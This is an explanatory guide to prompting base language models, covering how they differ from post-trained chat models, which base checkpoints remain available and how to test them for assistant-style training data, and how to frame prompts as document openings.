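# Prompting base models: how alignment researchers learn the skill and what it shows about language models

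## What a base model is and how it differs from a chat model

A base model is a large language model trained only to predict text. Given the opening of a document, it continues it. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start as base models. Their developers then train them further, in a stage called post-training, to turn them into chat models, which answer users in a fixed dialogue format.

Getting useful work out of a base model takes a different skill from making requests to an assistant. The user writes the beginning of a text whose natural continuation would contain what they want. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, took up this practice with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The practice led to some influential ideas about what language models are.

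### Tokens, prediction and sampling

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or emoji. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ are the tokens so far and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. For any text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. After "The capital of the United States is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Washington" but some on "a" and "located", because sentences on the web sometimes continue that way.

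Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns these probabilities from a very large collection of web pages, books, code and other documents. At each position, the model receives a penalty of −log p(the actual next token). The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty. Lambert's *Lecture 1* puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, at 3 to 5 terabytes per trillion.

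A model learns other skills by learning to predict text. A document that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution is hard to continue correctly without some procedure for multiplying, and a record of a chess game is hard to continue without the rules of chess. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses both examples to explain why developers start with text prediction even if they have no interest in it for its own sake.

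The distribution covers only one token, so a program generates a passage by running the model in a loop. On each pass, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the program draws one token at random according to them and adds it to the end of the text. The loop stops when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token or when the text fills the context window, the longest stretch the model can take in. The new text is the continuation. Because the draw is random, the same prompt gives different continuations on different runs, and the user can adjust how much they vary with settings such as temperature. Each token also becomes part of the text for every later prediction, so a chance draw in the first line can determine what the rest of the page looks like.

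### What post-training adds

The Olmo 3 models are a convenient example of the whole sequence because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and intermediate models from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of base training. Pretraining covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining adds 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The last stage prepares the model to handle long documents, using 50 or 100 billion tokens depending on the model's size. The result is Olmo 3 Base, the starting point for post-training.

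Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to predict the responses. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), SFT uses the same penalty as pretraining but leaves out the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to write replies but not users' questions. Much of the training data now comes from other models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the developers of the smaller Olmo 3 model used about 2.3 million examples from two existing models for its reasoning version.

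In preference training, a person or another model compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The classic method uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a score r. The scores are set up so that the probability of a judge preferring response A to response B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method used in Olmo 3, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Both methods evaluate a response as a whole and, unlike demonstrations, give the model examples of what to avoid.

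The newest method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. This method is central to training reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can also apply it directly to a base model, without first training it on demonstrations, as DeepSeek did to make R1-Zero.

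Post-training used to add little to the computation needed for pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI used 3,640 petaflop/s-days to pretrain GPT-3. Making InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version, took another 4.9 for training on demonstrations and 60 for reinforcement learning. For the larger Olmo 3 model, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine, on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Days on a cluster are a rougher measure than computation, and the nine days include repeated runs to find good settings, but the increase fits the trend Lambert reports towards more computing at every stage and a larger share for reinforcement learning.

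### The chat template

Post-training also trains the model to work in a specific format, which is set by a chat template, code that turns a list of messages into one sequence of tokens. Each message has a role: "system" for standing instructions from whoever deploys the model, "user" for the person typing, and "assistant" for the model's replies. The template puts control tokens around each message to mark its start, end and role. It usually then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes from there until it produces the token that closes the turn.

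Control tokens can differ even between chat models made from the same base model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for users of the company's software library, shows two such models from different teams and warns that using the wrong tokens makes chat models perform drastically worse. It also explains that if a program leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the chat model may continue writing the user's message. A chat model still continues a sequence of tokens by the same loop as a base model, but post-training has changed its parameters, and the template ensures that its input is always a dialogue in which the assistant speaks next.

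### The same question put to both

The difference is clearest when the prompt is a bare question. In one test from the InstructGPT work, the prompt was "What is the purpose of the list C in the code below?", followed by a short function that calculates binomial coefficients. GPT-3 continued the text as a believable multiple-choice exam, adding four lettered options that each named a different value the list might store. InstructGPT wrote a short paragraph explaining what the list does, though the researchers admit the explanation is not quite correct.

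When asked why one should eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 produced a list of further questions and answers on the flavour of the awakened mind. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more story assignments, none of which involved a frog. The researchers chose these prompts to make a point, but they did not select among the outputs, and they add that GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. A base model can therefore answer a question, but it may instead continue the prompt with some other kind of text.

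Also, nothing in particular makes a base model stop once it has given an answer. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an act of Congress on internet gambling and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, also named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms, and stopped. People who download a base model without knowing what it is tend to think the extra text is a fault. In a complaint on the code-sharing site GitHub titled *A large amount of irrelevant information is generated*, kennethxian (2023) asked why a newly released model had answered 1+1 and then kept writing. A contributor to the project explained that the first releases were only base models.

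The explanation lies in what the model has to go on. During pretraining it meets text from every sort of document, usually with no label, and to predict well it has to infer from the words so far which sort it is dealing with. One can write this as a sum over kinds of document d:

p(next token | text) = Σ_d p(d | text) × p(next token | text, d)

When a prompt contains only a question, many kinds of document remain plausible. The question could come from an exam paper, a forum thread, a list of interview questions or a help page, and only some of these have an answer on the next line. If the first token sampled is "A.", an exam paper becomes by far the most likely source, and options B, C and D are very likely to follow. This describes how an ideal predictor would assign probabilities; the network may or may not do anything similar internally.

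If this account is right, changing the text around a question should change how often a base model answers it, without any training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this fairly directly in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They gave six base models 500 mathematics questions, both bare and inside templates, one of which opens by describing a conversation between a user and an assistant who reasons before answering. Another model judged whether each output attempted an answer, whatever its quality, or merely continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the conversational opening. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which Liu and colleagues call a "nearly pure base model", answered bare questions least often. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models were the exception, as they answered every bare question. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen2.5 pretraining data contained questions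 joined to their answers. That would also fit the account, since for such a model an answer is a likely continuation of a bare question.

Prompting can recover part of what post-training provides. Marks and colleagues mention an early assistant that consisted of a base model and a prompt with fourteen sample conversations. But prompting does not replace post-training entirely. OpenAI's human raters preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt in 71%.

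Alignment researchers use terms from the simulator and persona theories of language models to distinguish a model from the characters it produces. The simulator is the predictive model, which runs when text is sampled from it. A simulacrum is a character or process that appears in the text the simulator generates. A persona is a character, with traits and aims, that a model can represent and voice. The Assistant is the persona whose replies developers train a chat model to produce.

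### Why alignment researchers practise on base models

A chat model's behaviour comes partly from pretraining and partly from post-training, and its replies do not show which part came from which. By working with the base model, a researcher can see what pretraining supplies on its own. They can then compare it with the chat model to get a first idea of what post-training added, and with long practice they form expectations specific enough for an experiment to disprove. For example, Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero, already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" in its solutions. Reinforcement learning had seemed to be the source of R1-Zero's "Aha moment", in which it stops in the middle of a solution to reconsider. It had made such passages more frequent, though they did not necessarily go with more accurate answers.

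Researchers disagree about how much of a chat model is already present in the base model. Lambert favours what he calls the elicitation interpretation, in which post-training mostly draws out abilities that the base model has but cannot easily show. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers revised the post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged. But the new post-training could also have taught the model something. The finished model's scores cannot show which explanation is right, and researchers increasingly study each stage of training separately. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* follows 13 versions of Olmo 3, starting with the base model, to find where outputs lose their variety. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions, stage by stage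 where developers have released the intermediate models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examines how text about AI in the pretraining data affects a model's alignment, and then applies demonstrations and preference training.

These comparisons assume that the base model has not been trained on the kind of data used in post-training, and this assumption is becoming harder to take for granted. The Olmo team put instructions and written-out reasoning into the midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training. A behavior seen in Olmo 3 Base may therefore come from general web text, or from a few billion tokens that the developers chose with an assistant in mind.

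## Choosing a model that is still a base model

The developers of the best-known assistants generally offer only post-trained versions of their models. Others release models labeled "base", but these differ in how much assistant-style text their training data contained, which limits what a researcher can conclude from them.

### What is available in late 2026

For several years the usual choice was davinci-002, which ran on OpenAI's servers and continued whatever text it was given. When OpenAI (2023) announced it as a replacement for older GPT-3 models, the company said it had no plans to release new models publicly through the same service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date, and by November the model was no longer on the list of those awaiting retirement. Outside researchers can therefore no longer rerun the experiments that used it.

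OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer base versions of their strongest models to the public. OpenAI let some outside researchers use the base version of GPT-4, but only by private arrangement. Anthropic objects to releasing the weights (the trained parameters) of any frontier model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a developer cannot revoke or update weights after releasing them, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). But this permanence helps researchers, because nobody can withdraw a downloaded model in the middle of a study. Meta, which released Llama 3.1 405B Base, withheld the weights of its newer Muse Spark model in April 2026, according to aicentral's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*.

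A model with open weights is not necessarily a base model either. The gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in 2025 are reasoning models, and Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba has not released a base version of Qwen 3 32B, its popular open model.

Many base models are still available to download. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the largest in the table below, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, and the smaller V4-Flash-Base. Arcee AI released checkpoints of another large model, introduced in *Trinity Large*, from two points in its training. The Olmo 3, Marin, Apertus and K2-V2 families are fully open, meaning that their developers publish the training data as well as the weights. Pythia is an older family of small models, and *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the model talkie.

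| Base model | Parameters | Active per token | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion tokens |
| Trinity-Large-Base | 398 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion tokens |
| Trinity-Large-TrueBase | 398 billion | 13 billion | 10 trillion tokens |
| Olmo 3 Base | 7 or 32 billion | all | up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtraining and long documents |
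| talkie-1930-13b-base | 13 billion | all | 260 billion tokens from before 1931 |
| Pythia | several sizes, including 6.9 billion | all | the Pile, a collection that predates ChatGPT |

The DeepSeek and Trinity models use only some of their parameters, the active ones, to process each token. This makes them faster, but the computer still has to hold every parameter in memory. Each parameter usually takes two bytes, or one after rounding to eight bits. The larger Olmo 3 model needs about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and Trinity-Large needs about 400 gigabytes even at one byte.

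Users often have to provide that memory themselves, since hosting companies concentrate on chat models. When Arcee launched Trinity-Large, it offered only the chat-ready version through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The download page for talkie-lm's *talkie-1930-13b-base* lists no company that hosts it. A service that accepts raw text may still not be running a base model. OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 Turbo in a completion mode, but Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) point out in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* that it too had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

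### Why the label "base" has become less exact

One reason is that people post chatbot transcripts on the web, where the next model's developers collect them. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted stock chatbot phrases in published training data. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile. In Dolma, a later collection of 2.6 trillion tokens, it occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens, or roughly 700 times in all. In the demonstrations that the Olmo team used to post-train its earlier OLMo 2 models, it occurs about 2,664 times per billion tokens.

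The transcripts in Dolma did not teach OLMo 2's base model to talk like an assistant by default, although Šekrst had expected them to. At the end of its training, the smallest OLMo 2 base model spoke as an AI in the first person in only 1.8% of samples. Across all its saved checkpoints, about three-quarters of such statements came from prompts that had begun a story about a chatbot. The model could write a chatbot as a character but seldom spoke as one unless the prompt led it to. This evidence comes from one model with a billion parameters, and Dolma only approximates its training data. Newer datasets probably contain more chatbot text. DeepSeek filters out web pages that look mass-produced or built from templates, but such a filter could easily miss a conversation pasted into a blog.

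Midtraining changes the data more, because here the developers choose what to add. Ettinger and colleagues publish the full list of sources for the 100 billion tokens of Olmo 3's midtraining. Grouped by kind, they come to:

| Kind of text | Share of midtraining |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.5% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9% |
| Code from public repositories | 10.0% |
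| Synthetic Python code | 10.0% |
| Synthetic written-out reasoning | 8.3% |
| Synthetic instructions and responses | 6.1% |
| Scientific PDFs | 5.0% |

More than half of this text is synthetic, usually meaning that another model wrote or rewrote it. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, and two other OpenAI models wrote some of the reasoning. The instructions and reasoning total about 14 billion tokens, only a quarter of one percent of Olmo 3 Base's training data. However, they come late in training, and Ettinger and colleagues cite studies suggesting that models memorise text most strongly when it appears near the end.

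Developers have a reason to include such data even if they never plan to build an assistant. The Olmo team ran midtraining with and without the instructions and reasoning, keeping the total token count the same. Including them raised the base model's average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. A company that wants its base model to compare well with others will probably include such data too.

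The team also tested whether to keep the chat template's control tokens in the instruction data. With them, the model kept producing control tokens in its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. When the team wrote the same template in ordinary words, the score was 46. The team removed the template and separated the messages with blank lines. As a result, Olmo 3 Base was trained on many exchanges between a user and an assistant but is unlikely to print a control token that would reveal this.

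Arcee released its TrueBase model for people who want to avoid this problem. "Most 'base' releases have some instruction data baked in," the company writes, and TrueBase has none. It is a copy of the model saved after 10 trillion tokens, before annealing, the gradual reduction of the learning rate (the size of each training update) towards the end of a run. The description of the ordinary version, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, places it "prior to any instruction tuning", which rules out a separate post-training stage but not instructions in the pretraining data.

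Even TrueBase's training data probably includes text written by models. Arcee had over 8 trillion synthetic tokens generated for the full training run of 17 trillion. Only 7 trillion tokens came after the TrueBase checkpoint, so if Arcee used all the synthetic text, at least 1 trillion tokens of it came before. Much of the synthetic text rephrases existing documents, which contaminates a base model less than assistant dialogue does but may still make its prose more uniform.

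Researchers can also use an earlier version of Olmo 3, such as the last checkpoint before midtraining, and compare it with the finished base model. Differences between them may not come from the instruction data, because the finished model has also trained on more mathematics and code, and at a lower learning rate, which itself affects performance.

### Testing a candidate

Many developers say little about their training data, so a model is worth testing before relying on it. The tests below use raw text with no chat template. A temperature of 1 is sensible because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* gives it as the recommended value for Olmo 3 Base.

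1. Give the model a few dozen bare questions and sample several continuations of each. A model close to pure text prediction will answer only some of the time. If it nearly always answers and then stops, it has probably trained on questions joined to answers, as Liu and colleagues suspected of Qwen2.5. The test cannot show at which stage this happened.

2. Write half of a forum page, with usernames, dates and two or three people who disagree, and break off in the middle of a post. A base model should finish the post in the same voice and go on to the next person. Milička and colleagues used the first 500 words of real texts as prompts and found that base models simply continued them. Chat models tended to treat the text as a task, for example by answering questions in it, summarising it or rating it. If tidy, neutral advice replaces the argument, the model has probably had a good deal of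 assistant training.

3. Start a self-description without mentioning AI, for instance with an interviewer who asks a guest to introduce themselves. The continuations should describe many different people. When Šekrst asked Pythia whether it was conscious, it produced speakers discussing meditation and interviewees answering a reporter. If a model often gives the name of a commercial assistant, its data probably included that assistant's conversations.

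4. Collect at least a thousand continuations of varied prompts and count phrases such as "as an AI" and "I'd be happy to help". Read the matches too, since some will be accidental. Šekrst found 62 first-person AI statements in 42,500 samples from a small Pythia model, a rate of 0.15%, and on inspection none of them was a real self-description.

The fourth test needs many samples because assistant phrases appear at low rates. If a model produces an assistant phrase with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the OLMo 2 base model's rate of 1.8%, a hundred samples would contain none about one time in six. If a thousand samples contain none, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, at least for prompts of that kind.

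A low rate does not prove that a model is a base model. The chat version of the same OLMo 2 model spoke as an AI in 33.8% of samples with its chat template but in only 5.2% without it, compared with 1.8% for the base model. If the model's family has a chat template, repeating the test inside it is therefore worthwhile. A large increase suggests post-training, though a base model may also sound more like an assistant when the text looks like a dialogue.

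Token probabilities can provide a further check. After the words "As an AI language model, I don't have", the OLMo 2 base model gave "access" a probability of 0.96 and "feelings" about 0.001. This fits ordinary text, where people write that they have no access to something far more often than that they have no feelings. After training on demonstrations, the model gave each word a probability of about 0.24. A high probability for "feelings" is a sign of assistant training, although other model families may have different starting values.

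Researchers should record enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests:

- The exact checkpoint and its training stage, since two models called "base" can come from different points in the same run.
- The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Models with different tokenizers divide the same sentence differently, so their probabilities per token are not directly comparable.
- The quantization, meaning any rounding of the weights to fewer bits, which can shift probabilities. DeepSeek distributes V4-Flash-Base in a mixed 8-bit format, while Milička and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits.
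- Any template or start-of-text token that the software adds to the prompt, often without showing it.

The prompts, sampling settings and number of samples belong in the same record.

### Old and clean or new and capable

Milička and colleagues compare davinci-002 to steel made before the first atomic tests, which is free of radioactive fallout. They write that newer base models such as Llama and Mistral may have been trained on the outputs of other language models. Davinci-002 is no longer available, and Pythia is the closest substitute in the table. Anyone can also search Pythia's training data, which OpenAI never allowed for davinci-002.

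Levine and colleagues went much further back, to books, newspapers, patents and court decisions from before 1931. Some later facts still got in through wrong dates and modern introductions to old books, and talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Scanning software also misreads old print, which makes it poor training material. In controlled tests, models trained on conventional scans reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

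To measure how much training on old text hurt performance, the team trained a second model on modern web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation as talkie. The modern model did better on standard tests. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar in basic language understanding and arithmetic. The pair is also useful for prompting experiments, because differences between the models are likely to come from their training text. The base version of talkie is the better choice, because the chat version learned partly from conversations with Anthropic's Claude.

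Newer models have much more knowledge. On a test of short factual questions, with 25 worked examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base scores 55%, against 28% for the base model of DeepSeek's previous generation. Many prompting techniques depend on this knowledge, because a model with little knowledge of a subject cannot convincingly continue a document about it. A beginner who practises only on Pythia may blame their prompts for failures caused by the model.

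If a behaviour appears in Pythia, chatbot transcripts are very unlikely to be the cause, because Pythia's training data contained almost none. If it appears only in a new model, the cause could be assistant text, greater size or more training. The larger Olmo 3 model is a reasonable compromise for someone starting out. It fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, its training data is public, and when a prompt gives a surprising result, the user can rerun it on the checkpoint from before midtraining.

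## Writing the prompt as the start of a document

To get a particular text from a base model, the user writes what would come just before that text in a document. For example, someone who wants an article summarised can paste it in and add the heading "Summary". This is usually more reliable than adding "Please summarise this", because a summary nearly always follows such a heading, while almost anything can follow a request on a web page.

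Users of GPT-3 worked out most of this technique by trial and error in 2020 and 2021. They advised beginners to imagine that someone had already written the text they wanted, and to ask what its title and opening sentences would be. Tests on newer base models support some of this advice better than the rest.

### Working backwards from the text

Suppose a researcher wants criticism of a small sleep study. The procedure has four steps:

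1. Name the output precisely. Here it might be three numbered objections to the design of the study, from someone who understands statistics.
2. Ask where such text occurs. Some journals publish the referees' reports on a paper, and these often contain numbered objections.
3. Write what comes before it there. This usually means a title, some sign of the source and author, and enough of the preceding text to lead into the output.
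4. Read the result as a stranger would, list the other ways it could continue, and change the prompt until those become unlikely.

The prompt might then look like this:

```
Peer Review File

Manuscript: Evening doses of vitamin D and sleep quality
in adults over 60: a randomised trial

Reviewer 2 (first round)

The authors gave 84 adults vitamin D in the morning or the
evening and asked them each week how well they had slept.
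The question is worthwhile, but I do not think the data
support the conclusion, for three reasons.

1.
```

The headings indicate a referee's report, and "first round" makes it less likely that the reviewer is already satisfied. The description of the trial provides material for the objections. Without it, the model would have to invent both the study and its flaws, so a real user should paste in the whole abstract or protocol. The words "for three reasons" and the final number make a paragraph of praise very unlikely. After the third objection, the model may continue with minor comments or the authors' reply, and the user can cut that text off.

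Bayes' rule shows which details are worth adding. If A and B are two kinds of document that the prompt could belong to, a new line changes the odds between them as follows:

p(A | text, line) / p(B | text, line) = [p(A | text) / p(B | text)] × [p(line | text, A) / p(line | text, B)]

If a referee's report and a student's homework are equally likely after the title, and "Reviewer 2 (first round)" is 50 times as common in reports, adding that line makes the odds 50 to 1 in favour of a report. A line that is equally common in both doesn't change the odds, however detailed it is, so a long prompt can constrain a model less than a short one.

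A prompt can give its source as a web address at the top, but an ordinary base model has rarely seen an address placed above the document it belongs to. Developers usually discard addresses, author names and dates that are stored separately from the text, as Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) point out in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested prompts with addresses on two small base models, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained mostly on documents with their web domains on top. They put a fitting, often invented, address before each test question, such as factquizmaster.com for general knowledge. The ordinary model's average score rose only from 55.7 to 55.8, while the other model's rose from 56.7 to 57.2.

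The prompts in that comparison also contained five worked examples, which may have left little for the address to improve. When Wikipedia's address was the only prompt, both models wrote less toxic text, though the effect was larger in the model trained with addresses. It therefore makes sense to show the source as it would appear inside the page, such as in a masthead, a byline or a "Peer Review File" heading.

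A user who can run the model twice for each token can also strengthen a frame arithmetically. Fan and colleagues did this with the scores, called logits, that a model computes before converting them to probabilities:

score = score without frame + γ × (score with frame − score without frame)

Setting γ to 1 is the same as ordinary prompting, and higher values give the frame more weight. Fan and colleagues used 1.5 on models they had trained with labels for topic and format. Raising γ changes the output probabilities, so this method is unsuitable for measuring the model's own.

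### Naming the task, or someone who would do it

In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) found that GPT-3 could do significantly better without solved examples in the prompt than with them. They suggested that in such cases examples mostly help the model locate a task it has already learned. If so, a good description of the task can do the same, and there are two main ways to write one.

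A direct specification names the task or uses a pattern that implies it. Examples are "Translate French to English" and a comment describing the return value of the unfinished Python function below it. Direct specification suits tasks that have a familiar name and usually appear in writing next to that name.

In specification by proxy, the user names a person or situation that people already associate with the wanted behaviour. A user who wants physics explained in plain language can write the title page of a public lecture by Richard Feynman. A user who wants patient explanations and quick correction of mistakes can start a scene between a teacher and a pupil, where the two normally occur together. Giving explicit instructions is riskier, because a character in a story who asks to be corrected may well be corrected far too much.

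A proxy also brings along everything else that people associate with it, such as a famous economist's political opinions or a Victorian doctor's ideas about medicine. Experts can be a poor choice for factual questions, at least in chat models. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that adding an expert persona to the prompt lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 71.6% to 68.0%. This may be because the persona pushes a model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts, in which case the result may not carry over to base models. Still, it is sensible to use proxies mainly for style and point of view, and to ask factual questions both with and without them.

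### Repairing a translation prompt

A prompt can name the task clearly and still leave room for the wrong continuation:

```
Translate French to English:
Le musée ferme à six heures.
```

The sentence means "The museum closes at six o'clock." A base model may well continue with a second French sentence, perhaps about the last guided tour, because passages set for translation are often longer than one line. A blank line after the sentence helps because the passage might end there, but a second French paragraph could still follow.

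Changing the first line to "Translate this French sentence to English" helps more, because further French would contradict it. Quotation marks around the sentence show where it ends, although it could still be the first line of a quoted conversation. Labels solve the problem:

```
Translate this French sentence to English.
French: Le musée ferme à six heures.
English:
```

Hardly anything except an English translation fits after the last label. This is constraint by format, where the layout of the prompt excludes unwanted continuations, though it doesn't ensure that the translation is good. The prompt should end at the colon, without a space after it, because in most tokenizers the space belongs to the next word's token. After the translation the model will probably start another "French:" line, so the user tells the program to stop at the first line break.

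Users of OpenAI's early models applied the same approach to sorting numbers. Aivean's *Evaluate Codex accuracy on random list sorting task*, a script from 2021, tested Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on code. The prompt is a short tutorial on Python's sort function. It ends with "For example:", a list of 20 random numbers, and the line "list.sort() =>". In a tutorial, the sorted list would come next. A real Python session would print nothing there, because list.sort() rearranges the list without returning it, so the prompt depends on tutorial writers' habit of showing the result anyway.

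This became a standard example of document framing because GPT-3 sorted lists better with it. Later reruns on davinci-002 and the base version of Mixtral 8x7B found no clear advantage over a plain prompt, probably because newer models recognise a sorting task without help. An elaborate frame is therefore worth testing against a plain version before use.

### Writing the first words of the answer

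On harder tasks, a small change to the text can still make a large difference to a current base model. The strongest evidence comes from *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, in which Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) gave base models mathematics problems and fixed only the first two tokens of the answer. For the smaller Olmo 3 Base model, the tokens were a full stop with a blank line, then "Okay". They raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 42% to 78%. A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. For the base version of Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

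Longer answers do not fully explain the gain. Some other openings produced answers twice as long as the "Okay" answers but scored lower than no fixed opening. A line break followed by "Answer" led to a short answer with little working.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the opening works because of the training documents that begin with it. In the Olmo midtraining data, "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning texts. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller midtraining set and trained the model again from the same earlier checkpoint. With "Chicken" as the opening, this model's accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited set. Given a factorisation problem and the same opening, the model trained without the edit made up a problem about chicken nuggets.

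In another run they also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. After "Okay," the model then wrote a new question instead of solving the one it had, and accuracy fell to 0.2%. The effect of instructions depended on training text in the same way. After a similar edit, "Think duck duck goose" produced reasoning about as well as "Think step by step".

This is good causal evidence for document framing, although much of the text involved was synthetic reasoning that the developers had added. "Okay" already improved accuracy before midtraining, so the effect does not come only from that stage. But a model trained on older text may need a different opening, and the best opening also varied with the format of the prompt.

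Wang and colleagues selected an opening without using an answer key. They listed 20 openings that the model was already likely to write, and used each one to sample 16 answers to each of 30 problems. They discarded openings that too often led to no answer, then chose the one whose answers agreed with each other most. For the Olmo model, the chosen opening scored within about one percentage point of the best of 500 openings they tested.

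### Why careless prompts get careless text

A text also contains signs of its author's competence, and a good predictor continues at the same level. If the opening of an essay is vague and badly spelled, the model's continuation probably will be too, even if the model could write better. GPT-3 users often gave this as a reason to fix typos in a prompt.

The best measurements come from code, where a program can count the mistakes. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex, reports that the model wrote more bugs after buggy code than after clean code. The researchers doubted that confusion from unfamiliar input explained much of this, because the training data contained plenty of poor code with similar mistakes. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) adds that larger models wrote more correct code overall, but the gap between buggy and clean prompts grew with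 size, as one would expect if better predictors are also better at continuing bad code.

Imitation does not explain every such failure. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested models on unfinished programs with small changes that could make the usual completion wrong. The share of correct programs fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3%, depending on the model. One suggested reason is that the models wrote the usual completion regardless of the change. Another is that they responded to the change but could not work around it, because good code rarely contains such patterns.

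Memory can produce a similar result. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on real programs cut off just before a line that had once contained a bug. About 44% of the bugs the models wrote were identical to the historical ones. The models had probably seen some of these programs in training, so this is weak evidence that they judged the quality of the code above.

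Post-training does not remove the problem. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into conversations with chat models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Performance fell by 38% on mathematics and 40% on coding, and in tests with smaller models, repeating the mistake strengthened the effect. The models often repeated the specific error they had been shown, which is a simpler process than inferring that an author is incompetent.

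For prose, the evidence that a prompt's quality affects the continuation is mostly users' experience, but the precautions take little effort. A user should write the prompt as carefully as they want the model to write, and correct mistakes in each continuation before asking for more, because any that remain become part of the next prompt. A precise first paragraph is better evidence of a capable author than praise such as "a brilliant essay", which is more typical of advertisements than of brilliant essays.

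### Signs that the frame has failed

The most common sign that a prompt fits more than one kind of document is that the model writes in the wrong genre. GPT-3 users who asked for a literary parody sometimes got short reviews of famous novels, because a title and a description of a parody can also appear on a review page. Adding the first two or three sentences of the parody to the prompt usually fixed this. More generally, the user can ask what kind of document the unwanted text belongs to and find the line in the prompt that allows it.

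Another sign is that the model loops, repeating a sentence or a pattern. Short or unnatural prompts encourage loops because they give the model little to continue from, and repetition is always a possible continuation. More context often helps, though sampling settings can also cause loops. A loop can also change what the text appears to be about. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* describes GPT-3 repeating the word "and" and then introducing an essay on how to use GPT-2. Web pages about GPT-2 had often quoted such loops, so the loop made it more likely that the text was a page about language models.

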